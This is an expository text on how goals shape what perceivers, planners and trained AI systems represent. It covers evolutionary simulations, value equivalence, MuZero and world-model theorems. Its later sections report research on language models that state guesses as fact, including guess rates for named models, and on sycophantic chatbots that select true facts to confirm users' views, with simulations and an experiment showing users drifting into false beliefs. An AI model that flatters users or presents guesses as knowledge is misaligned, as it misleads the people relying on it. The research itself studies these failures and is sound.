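2. In each of 100 rounds, an agent had a choice of between 2 and 11 amounts. It knew the payoff function for that round, worked out which color was better on average, and chose something of that color.
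3. Agents had offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Each of the 11 colors in an offspring's perception had a one in a thousand chance of switching.

An agent saw a given amount as the same color whatever its current goal. Its perception counted as veridical if the amounts it saw as red were all higher or all lower than those it saw as green. About 99 percent of the starting agents failed this test. Berke and colleagues also left out payoff functions that only rise or only fall, because those trivially favor veridical perception.

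They tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each. With one payoff function, the most common strategy at the end was veridical in 8 percent of simulations. That share rose to 12 percent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000.

In a second set of simulations, two goals rather than thousands were enough to favor veridical strategies, as long as the goals were different enough. When the two payoff functions were nearly identical, veridical strategies performed best in about 10 percent of runs. That rose to 91 percent when the functions overlapped by about half, and to 100 percent when they overlapped by about a tenth.

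Perception can be very incomplete and still count as "veridical" here. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 percent of the final agents split the 11 amounts into two groups near the middle, so they could accurately tell whether an amount was high or low, but nothing more. Berke and colleagues also assume that similar amounts have similar payoffs, and they accept that an animal with few goals, perhaps a dung beetle, may fit Hoffman's theory.

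The assumption that perception doesn't change with goals matters most, because an animal that could see the pools one way when laying eggs and another when hungry wouldn't need one way of seeing them that compromises between the two goals. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is controversial. Attention does change apparent contrast, but that is a much smaller change than making fresh and salty water look alike at some times and different at others.

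Hoffman and a colleague suggested in 2012 that having more goals wouldn't necessarily make perception more truthful, and called for detailed mathematical models. Dalla Riva supplies one. For any two states of the world, he squares the difference in their payoffs on each task and averages the squares over the tasks. The larger the result, the more an animal loses by seeing the two states as the same. For the freshest and saltiest pools, the difference is 0 for eggs and 10 for larvae, so if the tasks are equally important the result is (0 + 100) / 2, or 50. For the two middle pools it is (0 + 4) / 2, or 2.

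Dalla Riva proves that when one fixed code has to serve many tasks, selection favors a code that distinguishes exactly those states whose payoffs differ on at least one of the tasks, as far as the animal's capacity allows. With a single task, his model gives Hoffman's result. Neither result requires an animal to represent anything falsely, because merging two states just leaves out the difference between them.

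Some goals may also need a more detailed model of the world. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) distinguishes tasks for which shortcuts are enough from tasks, such as visual perception, that need a true internal model.

### Planning with fewer obstacles

People may not be able to change how everything looks whenever their goals change, but they can change what they think about. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked whether people planning a route keep only the obstacles that matter to it. They call such a simplified picture a "construal" and define its value as

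VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation". The set of obstacles a person keeps in mind is c, and π_c is the best plan she could make if those were the only obstacles. U(π_c) is how well this plan would work in the real maze, with every obstacle present. C(c) is the mental cost, measured as the number of obstacles in c.

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and a plan's value drops by 1 for each step it takes and each obstacle the planner considers. The direct route looks as if it takes 10 steps, but one obstacle blocks it, and the way around takes 14. The other six are on neither route. Someone who ignores all seven will plan to take the direct route and get stuck. Someone who considers all seven will find the longer route, for a value of −14 − 7, or −21. Someone who considers only the obstacle on the direct route will find the same route, for −14 − 1, or −15. She doesn't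 go near that obstacle, but she needs to know about it to see why she should take the longer route.

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze. Afterward they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, which Ho and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. When the model's probability that a person would include an obstacle rose by one standard deviation, awareness rose by 0.133 on average. Ho and colleagues also split the 84 obstacles twice, first by whether the model predicted that people would include them and then by whether people were more or less aware of them. The two splits had a correlation of about 0.52, which is a clear relationship with many exceptions.

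Another experiment used mazes with important obstacles far from the best route. After each maze, people saw two possible obstacles and said which one had been there. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether people had just remembered whatever caught their eye or lay near their path. They had one group look at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning, and another follow a trail of "breadcrumbs" along routes that earlier participants had taken. These groups' answers explained part of the effect. After the researchers allowed for them, the model still helped to predict accuracy, confidence and awareness. Its coefficient for accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, but its coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039 and its coefficient for awareness from 0.175 to 0.054. In another version, people had to move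 the mouse over hidden obstacles to see them, and the model predicted which ones they looked at and for how long. It also remained a significant predictor on all nine measures when the analysis included ten other predictors, among them distance from the route and several alternative theories of planning.

None of this shows that people calculate the formula. Ho and colleagues' program tried every combination of obstacles, which for seven obstacles means 128 plans, and they leave open how people find a good construal. The mazes were also easy to take in, and everyone knew that obstacles block movement, whereas the seaweed farmers who ignored pod size did not know what mattered.

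Leaving the wrong thing out of a representation can be more serious outside a maze. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same approach to driving, where a driver who thinks only about the car she is passing may hit another one in the passing lane. But people can use richer representations when they need them. In *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), people judged which color was most common in a display of colored circles. When the task required little, a model that kept only the most probable color best explained their choices. As the task required more, the best model kept the top two colors, and then information about all of them.

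In the formal model, a plan that ignores six obstacles is false and not only incomplete, because it treats their squares as open and would wrongly predict that the dot could pass through them. The error does no harm as long as the planned route avoids those squares. Judging a representation by whether its errors affect the plan is close to what machine-learning researchers call value equivalence. People, however, can ignore an obstacle without believing that the space is empty. In the memory test, they were less confident about the obstacles that the model expected them to leave out, so they seem to have had some idea of where their knowledge of the maze was incomplete.

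## What a trained system represents of its environment

The people who solved Ho and colleagues' mazes chose which obstacles to think about. In an AI system, much of this selection happens in advance, during training, which adjusts the system to increase or reduce a quantity called the training objective.

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable values, called parameters. Suppose engineers train one to judge from photographs whether figs are ripe. They show it a photograph, measure how far its answer is from the right one, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of photographs, the network responds to color because that reduces the error. The table under the figs makes no difference to the error, so training doesn't push the network to register tables. It may register them anyway, since training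 doesn't push it to drop a harmless distinction unless it is short of room for useful ones. But if the ripe figs in the photographs mostly lay on wooden tables, training would push the network to respond to wood.

A training objective resembles a desire in that it determines which distinctions are worth keeping, but the two have little else in common. The network needn't want a low error or even represent the error, and the engineers can discard the objective after training without changing what the network does. A forager who becomes thirsty starts noticing water the same day, but the network won't start noticing tables just because its owners have become interested in them. In this respect the objective is more like natural selection, which would favor a frog whose eyes pick out good pools whether or not the frog wants anything.

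### Reward and attention in a driving system

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting, and its objective is to maximize the total reward it collects. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) examined whether changing the reward changes which inputs a driving system draws on. It compared three systems with the same design, trained on the same recorded traffic. The first lost points for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The second also gained points for progress along its route and lost points for leaving the route. The third had all these rewards and penalties, plus others for comfort, speeding and near-collisions.

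Each system received 280 items of information at every moment, including 200 points on the road, 40 items about other road users and 10 points on the planned route. An early step in the network gave each item a weight, called "attention", and the weights added up to 100 percent.

| Reward | Attention to planned route | Attention to road layout | Driving accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations only | 7.1% | 63.2% | 96.7% |
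| Violations and route | 33.5% | 42.7% | 97.3% |
| All terms | 16.4% | 52.1% | 97.4% |

The first row's attention figures come from only three driving scenarios, and the others from fifty. Still, the difference between the second and third systems is large, and it doesn't show in their accuracy, which is nearly equal. The third system also gave more weight to other road users, 5.6 percent compared with 4.2. When no collision threatened, it still gave them more weight in 16 of 26 scenarios, by an average of 151 percent in those 16. In the other ten, it gave them the same weight or less.

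Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute this watchfulness to the penalty for near-collisions. That is plausible, but the third reward also added terms for speed and comfort, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect. They also seem to have analyzed only one trained system for each reward, so some of the differences could come from chance in training.

They caution that attention weights are not an explanation, because they may not reflect how an input leads to a decision. An item with a small weight might still determine the steering, and later steps in the network might ignore an item with a large one. They claim only that the reward affects how the weights are distributed. So the system that gave its route 7 percent of its attention may have registered less about the route, but the figure doesn't show that it represented anything about the route falsely.

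### Value equivalence

A system that plans ahead needs a model of its environment to predict what its actions would lead to. Researchers used to train such models to predict as much as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model should only have to predict accurately what the system will use.

Their definition needs three terms. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state of the environment. A value function gives each state a number, usually the reward a system can expect from there on. A Bellman update revises the value of a state by looking one step ahead:

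(T_π v)(s) = expected value of [ r(s, A) + γ × v(S′) ]

Here π is the policy, A is the action it picks in state s, r is the immediate reward, v is the current value function, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

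where T̃_π is the same update calculated with the model. The definition doesn't require the model to predict the next state correctly.

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with two doors. The room behind each door is sometimes lit and sometimes dark, and the doors sometimes jam.

| | Lit room | Dark room | Door jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Right door | 20% | 70% | 10% |

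The robot's only goal is to recharge, and every room has a charger. Its value function assigns 10 to either kind of room and 0 to the hallway, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A model could merge the two kinds of room and predict that each door leads to "a room" 90 percent of the time. The update for each door is then 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0), or 8.1, the same as with the true probabilities. The merged model is therefore value equivalent for the policies "go left" and "go right" and this value function. The model is partial because it leaves out the light, but it contains nothing false.

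A model that swapped the two rows of the table would also give 8.1 for each door but be wrong about both. Value equivalence treats these two models alike because neither affects recharging.

Now the owner wants the robot to turn off lamps. A lit room is worth 10, and a dark room or the hallway is worth 0. With the true probabilities, going left is worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, and going right is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. In the merged model, all rooms must have the same value, so the doors look equally good. If the robot picks one at random, it will get 3.6 on average. With the swapped model, it would go right and get only 1.8 on average.

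Adding the new value function to the set excludes both models. For the left door, the recharging function requires only that the chances of a lit room and a dark room add up to 90 percent. The lamp function requires the chance of a lit room to be 60 percent. Together they imply a 30 percent chance of a dark room and a 10 percent chance of a jam, both of which are correct.

Grimm and colleagues prove this in general. Enlarging either set can only reduce the number of admissible models. When the sets include every policy and every value function, only the true model remains, or none if the system can't represent the true one. In a finite environment with known rewards, it is enough to have one policy per action and as many independent value functions as there are states. (The robot needed only two functions for three states because probabilities must add up to 100 percent.) Berke and colleagues'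 simulations of perception with changing goals suggest the same conclusion.

A system with limited capacity may do better with a false or partial model. Grimm and colleagues show that training a small model to predict every transition as well as possible may fail to make it value equivalent, even when it could be exactly so, because the training compromises among all the things the model might predict. In their experiments on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when the models were small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the term "task-relevant misspecification" for a model that can be right about value but wrong about what the system would observe.

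### MuZero's model

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). According to *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), which studies the theory of MuZero-style learning in a standard control problem, it matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero planned with a simulator that followed the rules, while MuZero learned its own model. It chose a move as follows:

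1. One network turned recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A second network took a hidden state and a possible action, and predicted the reward and the next hidden state.
3. A third predicted the value of a hidden state and which actions looked promising.
4. A search used these predictions to try out many sequences of actions.

MuZero was trained to match its predicted rewards, values and actions to real rewards and the results of its search. The objective didn't require its hidden states to reproduce the board or screen, so they could leave out anything that didn't help with those three predictions.

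*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model was value equivalent. The study trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards a step or two ahead almost perfectly, but their errors grew over longer horizons, even for MuZero's own policy. Errors were also larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training gave poor evaluations of the policies that the same agents adopted later.

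MuZero's model learned from games in which MuZero chose the moves, so it faced the forager's problem with fruit she has stopped trying. If the model underrates an unfamiliar way of playing, searching the model longer won't reveal the mistake. He et al. showed this by removing the learned preferences that normally guide the search. In the pole task, the search still worked somewhat, but much less well than with a perfect model. In the other two tasks, it failed completely. The preferences normally kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate, so MuZero played well partly because it rarely relied on the inaccurate parts.

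In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained another network alongside MuZero to turn its hidden states back into pictures, so they could see what the states contained. In Go and the board game Gomoku, the pictures were mostly right for a few imagined moves and became blurry by about twenty. The pictures were worse in Atari games, where small moving objects blurred or vanished. In Breakout, the ball was missing even before the model had imagined any moves.

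MuZero probably did keep track of the ball in Breakout, since a player can't do well without doing so. The network that reconstructed the pictures may have left the ball out because it covers very few pixels, so the network's training objective barely penalized the omission. Guei and colleagues also found that MuZero could still play well when its imagined states were inaccurate, because searching over many possible moves made up for some of the errors. Very large searches, however, made its play worse.

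In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) later proved that MuZero's training objective and others like it can favor the wrong model if the model makes random predictions. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state worth 10 and a state worth 0, and the model could also predict a state worth 4. Training compares the value of a randomly predicted state with the value of the state that occurs, and penalizes the squared difference. The true model is off by 10 half the time, for an average penalty of 50. A model that always predicts the state worth 4 is off by 6 or by 4, for an average penalty of 26. Training would favor this second model, though it is wrong about where the action leads and about the action's average value, which is 5.

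The original MuZero avoids this problem because its model predicts a single outcome for each action. For models with random predictions, Voelcker and colleagues correct how the model is learned by subtracting the part of the penalty that comes from the model's own randomness. They recommend a different method for learning the values.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

MuZero had one objective in each game, but an agent that can achieve many different goals has less freedom to misrepresent its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, anyone who observes how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

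Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when the agent pushes it. We tell the agent to push the door 100 times and to achieve one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. The agent has to commit to one outcome with its first action, say by pressing a blue button for "at most k" or a red one for "more than k". If the door opens 70 percent of the time, a capable agent will press red when k is 50 and blue when k is 90. By trying different values of k, we can find where it switches, which should be near 70, without looking inside the agent.

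The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It also has to be competent. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads to a certain state with probability p, the estimate of p is then off by at most

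√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 7 percentage points when n is 101 and 0.7 points when n is 10,001. The proof uses only n of the possible goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens one time in a thousand, the error bound for n = 101 is about five times the probability, so the agent could behave as if it never happened. There is no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate goals, since Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

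The method's estimates were also accurate on average for agents that broke the assumptions. These agents learned an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and failed completely at some goals. The estimates improved as the agents got better at long goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. Randomizing makes the estimates less precise but doesn't let an agent avoid encoding the probabilities. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), a related result shows that agents that do well however someone intervenes on their environment must have learned roughly what causes what.

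Other researchers doubt that any real agent is competent at every long goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent looks only at the current state and isn't perfect, then for any required success rate, there is a goal long enough that the agent will fall short of that rate. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may model the login page accurately and most other pages badly, and still complete its purchases. For p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the paper's bound on the error for a single tested transition is about 3 points, less than half the earlier bound. But the procedure compares the agent's behavior with a reference value for the true probability, so a tester can certify the agent's knowledge only where she already has such a value.

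None of these theorems shows that an agent consults a model when it plans. Richens and colleagues say theirs establishes only that the policy contains the information, not how the agent uses it or what the agent knows. An observer might extract the door's probability from the agent's choices even if nothing inside the agent stands for that probability separately.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

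Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a system that predicts very well but seems not to have learned the law behind its data. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only to predict the planets' next positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in those positions.

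Newton's mechanics explains these orbits by the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned to rely on these quantities by giving it small amounts of further training on 100 new tasks, in which the right answer was a simple function of them. A system that already organized orbits by these quantities should treat similar cases alike, but the transformer often gave similar answers for very different cases and different answers for similar ones.

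They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and it did poorly. When they searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the five formulas, the force didn't depend on distance. Because the formulas were fitted to poor predictions, they may mostly reflect noise, and it would be too strong to conclude that the system had learned five rival laws. But the same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison system that received the true quantities.

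These findings don't conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the theorem concerns agents that achieve many goals by acting, and the orbit transformer took no actions and had a single objective. The theorem also guarantees only that an agent encodes how likely each next state is. A system could do that for planets without representing force, much as Kepler described orbits accurately before Newton explained them.

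Richens and colleagues suggest that an implicit model learned from some tasks could in principle support many others, but the transformer's accuracy at predicting orbits did not ensure that it could do other tasks. Its representation of the solar system was partial while it only predicted positions, and it gave false answers when the researchers asked it for forces.

Besides the objective, the way the transformer received positions contributed to the failure, according to *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer began with no information about which bins were neighbors. It never fully learned their order, and without accurate positions it could hardly work out distances or forces.

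Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data to make the predictions more stable. They varied how many past positions the network was given. A network given a long history predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had, while one given only the most recent positions came to represent forces. Both were trained to predict the next position, so the objective alone didn't determine what they represented. However, the researchers already knew that under Newton's laws the last two positions are enough to predict the next, and someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know how much history to withhold.

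### A shortcut in Othello

Shortcut learning occurs when a system relies on a cue that works in training but fails in new conditions, as the fig network would if it relied on wooden tables. Vafa and colleagues found a well-defined case in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. They trained five types of network to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. They never showed the networks a board, but about 90 percent or more of the networks' top predictions were legal.

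To predict legal moves, a network needs information about which squares are open to the next player, but not the color of every disc. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so a network could represent them the same way and still predict legal moves just as well, as the robot could with lit and dark rooms.

To test whether the networks did this, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks briefly on 100 examples at a time. They then used new examples to measure whether a network gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board, and whether it gave different labels to different boards. A perfect score on each measure was 1.

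| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Without training on Othello moves | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| After training on Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict moves made all five types of network, including the transformer, worse at telling boards apart. They were more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same moves. A network trained to reconstruct the whole board often got discs wrong, yet the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the right moves.

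The shortcut can cause errors when the task changes. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to judge which color had more discs, which had more along the edges, and whether black had more in the top half or the bottom half. Networks that had done better on the labeling test generally did better on these tasks. Two boards with the same legal moves can differ in which color has more discs. A network that represented them identically would name the same color for both and be wrong about at least one.

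## What a trained system says, and what it leaves out

The Othello network gave wrong answers about boards it had failed to tell apart. A language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can also mislead people about things it does represent. The forager does something similar when she knows of two good fig trees but tells the camp about only one.

Some evidence suggests that models represent their own uncertainty but leave it out of their answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that activity inside a model helps predict whether its answer is correct. A model can therefore state a date without qualification even when its internal activity indicates that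 the date is probably wrong.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to imitate a large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it to produce answers that score well on automatic tests or with human raters. Because the scores depend on the output, this stage can change a model's output without greatly changing what the model represents. Post-training can favor false statements, or true ones that leave out something important.

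### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Some of these errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the text poorly.

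Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from declining, so guessing is always the better choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine were graded this way. The tenth might still give "I don't know" a lower score than an answer with errors.

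They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. If p is the chance that the model is right, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90 percent, a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9. A model that is 95 percent likely to be right gains 0.5 points on average by answering, while one that is 80 percent likely to be right loses 1 point on average and should decline.

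A guess on an exam doesn't deceive anyone, because examiners know that students guess. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date has no such understanding with it, so they will probably take a plain answer as a sign that the chatbot has the information. As with the transit map, whether the answer misrepresents anything beyond the date depends on conventions that the user and the chatbot may not share.

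The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the firm's test of factual knowledge, which deducts points for wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at launch, with 39 percent of questions right. But it gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the remaining questions, which it could have declined to answer, so it gave about 49 wrong answers for every 39 right ones.

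The figures for newer models vary widely. The October 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Month | Guesses, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October | 11% |
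| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 59% |

A model can have a high rate and still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, but Artificial Analysis found only one model that answered more questions correctly. A model with a higher rate can also be more useful. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, while Argon gets 48 right and about 2 wrong. Carbon is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but Argon is better if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm.

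These figures fit Kalai and colleagues' explanation but don't confirm it, since they don't include information about how the companies trained their models. They do show that a capable model doesn't have to guess half the time when it doesn't know the answer.

In the November tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about computer code because it left out key facts more often. Nothing suggests that it left out one kind of fact more than another, so its answers may have been incomplete without being slanted.

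### A chatbot that tells only the truth

Omissions are more dangerous when they depend on what the user would like to hear. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or please its user, and training on human ratings encourages it because people tend to rate agreement highly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could lead a perfectly rational user into a false belief. They were responding to reports of people becoming convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One organization had documented almost 300 such cases.

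In their model, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In fact they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, at random, in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing the other way.
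3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random.

Suppose one headline reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction. If the user has voiced doubts about vaccines, a sycophantic chatbot can tell her about the allergic reaction. One that is free to invent things can also tell her that the study found a link.

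Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50 percent and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how often she became at least 99 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. With one that was always sycophantic and free to invent, it happened in half the conversations, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user voiced first.

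Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. The rate of harm still rose with π, and was significantly higher than the impartial chatbot's even when π was 0.1. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of π for leading models of 0.5 to 0.7.

Arithmetic shows how true statements can do this. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful chatbot that is always sycophantic can support her if at least one of its two facts points that way. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent, compared with 40 percent for an impartial chatbot. When she says that vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot gives her a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 16 percent of the time. While she is evenly divided, these chances average 40 percent, so she is no worse off than with an impartial chatbot.

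But three misleading facts in a row would make her 77 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous. Once her confidence passes about 71 percent, she voices that opinion so often that most of the facts she hears are misleading, and each misleading fact makes another more likely. If the conversation had no time limit, about 15 percent of users would reach 99 percent confidence in the falsehood, compared with fewer than 1 percent of users of an impartial chatbot.

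The user makes the same mistake as Polder's uninformed critics, who treat the facts they notice as if they hadn't been selected. Her position is worse than theirs because the selection depends on her own opinion, so a little bad luck early on can lead her to a firm belief.

### Why a warning helps only partly

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user an accurate description of how the chatbot chooses its replies but didn't tell her the value of π. She began by treating every value as equally likely and used the chatbot's replies to learn about both vaccines and π.

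At every value of π, the warned user ended up with the false belief much less often than a user who trusted the chatbot. If the chatbot could make things up and was sycophantic most of the time, she soon noticed and discounted what it told her. She was more at risk when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, where she still ended up with the false belief significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

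A truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect, and the numbers in their model support this. A chatbot that can invent facts can agree with her every time, which reveals its sycophancy. A truthful chatbot that is always sycophantic supports her false opinion 64 percent of the time. If her opinion were true and the chatbot impartial, 60 percent of the facts would support it, so the two situations look almost the same to her.

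She could tell a truthful sycophant from an impartial chatbot by arguing for the opposite opinion. If she said that vaccines were safe, a truthful sycophant would support her 84 percent of the time, while an impartial chatbot would support her only 40 percent of the time if vaccines really were dangerous. But in the model, how often she voices an opinion matches how strongly she believes it, so she makes this check less often as she becomes more confident. A real user could argue the other side deliberately, or ask questions without giving an opinion.

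Someone who knows exactly how a source selects its facts can correct for it. The informed user knows the form of the chatbot's selection rule but not its strength, which still gives her a lot of protection. Averaged over the values of π she considers possible, her beliefs are calibrated, so when she becomes 99 percent confident she is wrong at most once in a hundred times. On that average, no more than about 1 percent of conversations can convince her that safe vaccines are dangerous. The remaining errors fall mostly on people whose chatbots flatter them in ways that are hard to detect. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tenth of a percent of a billion users is a million people.

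They compare the chatbot to a prosecutor facing a judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor commits to a method of investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge correctly thinks each of these 60 has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, and convicts them all. The judge is perfectly calibrated, but the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

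The ideal reasoner in Chandra and colleagues' study learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, whereas a real person can ask a doctor. So they aren't quite right to argue that if this reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people can't be expected to do better. However, real people don't always use their access to other sources. Chandra and colleagues mention two users whose conversations show that they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery and kept spiraling anyway.

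### Examples that fit the guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths tested a similar kind of selection on people. They adapted a classic task in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Many people guess that the numbers go up by two, and then look at more examples that go up by two. In their version, the rule was only that all three numbers were even.

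Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and a 40 percent chance that it is "any even numbers". Suppose also that one example in ten would go up by two if any even numbers were allowed. Seeing an example that goes up by two raises her confidence in the narrow rule to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 94 percent, and seeing any other example reduces it to zero.

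An impartial source would draw its examples from the true rule, so nine times in ten it would refute the narrow one. On average, her confidence in the narrow rule would fall from 60 percent to about 9 percent. A sycophantic source draws its examples from whichever rule she has just proposed. If she proposes the narrow rule 60 percent of the time, then 64 percent of the time she sees an example that goes up by two, and her average confidence in that rule is 0.64 × 94, or 60 percent, the same as before. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, such a source leaves average confidence unchanged. As a group, users learn nothing about the rule, although most become more certain of what they already thought.

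The experiment had 557 participants. Each saw three sets of numbers, starting with 2-4-6. After each set, they proposed a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then supplied the next set.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
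| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8 percent found the rule.

The default chatbot's results were close to those of the chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as those with the default chatbot. Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned that comparison, and more people in the random group dropped out, but the difference is too large for either to explain easily. They had planned to compare confirming examples with contradicting ones, but the difference in discovery rates there could have been chance.

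About 70 percent of the people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule. But the group's confidence fell sharply, so most of them probably realized they didn't have the answer. In the default group, where the chatbot chose the examples, 94 percent failed and confidence rose slightly.

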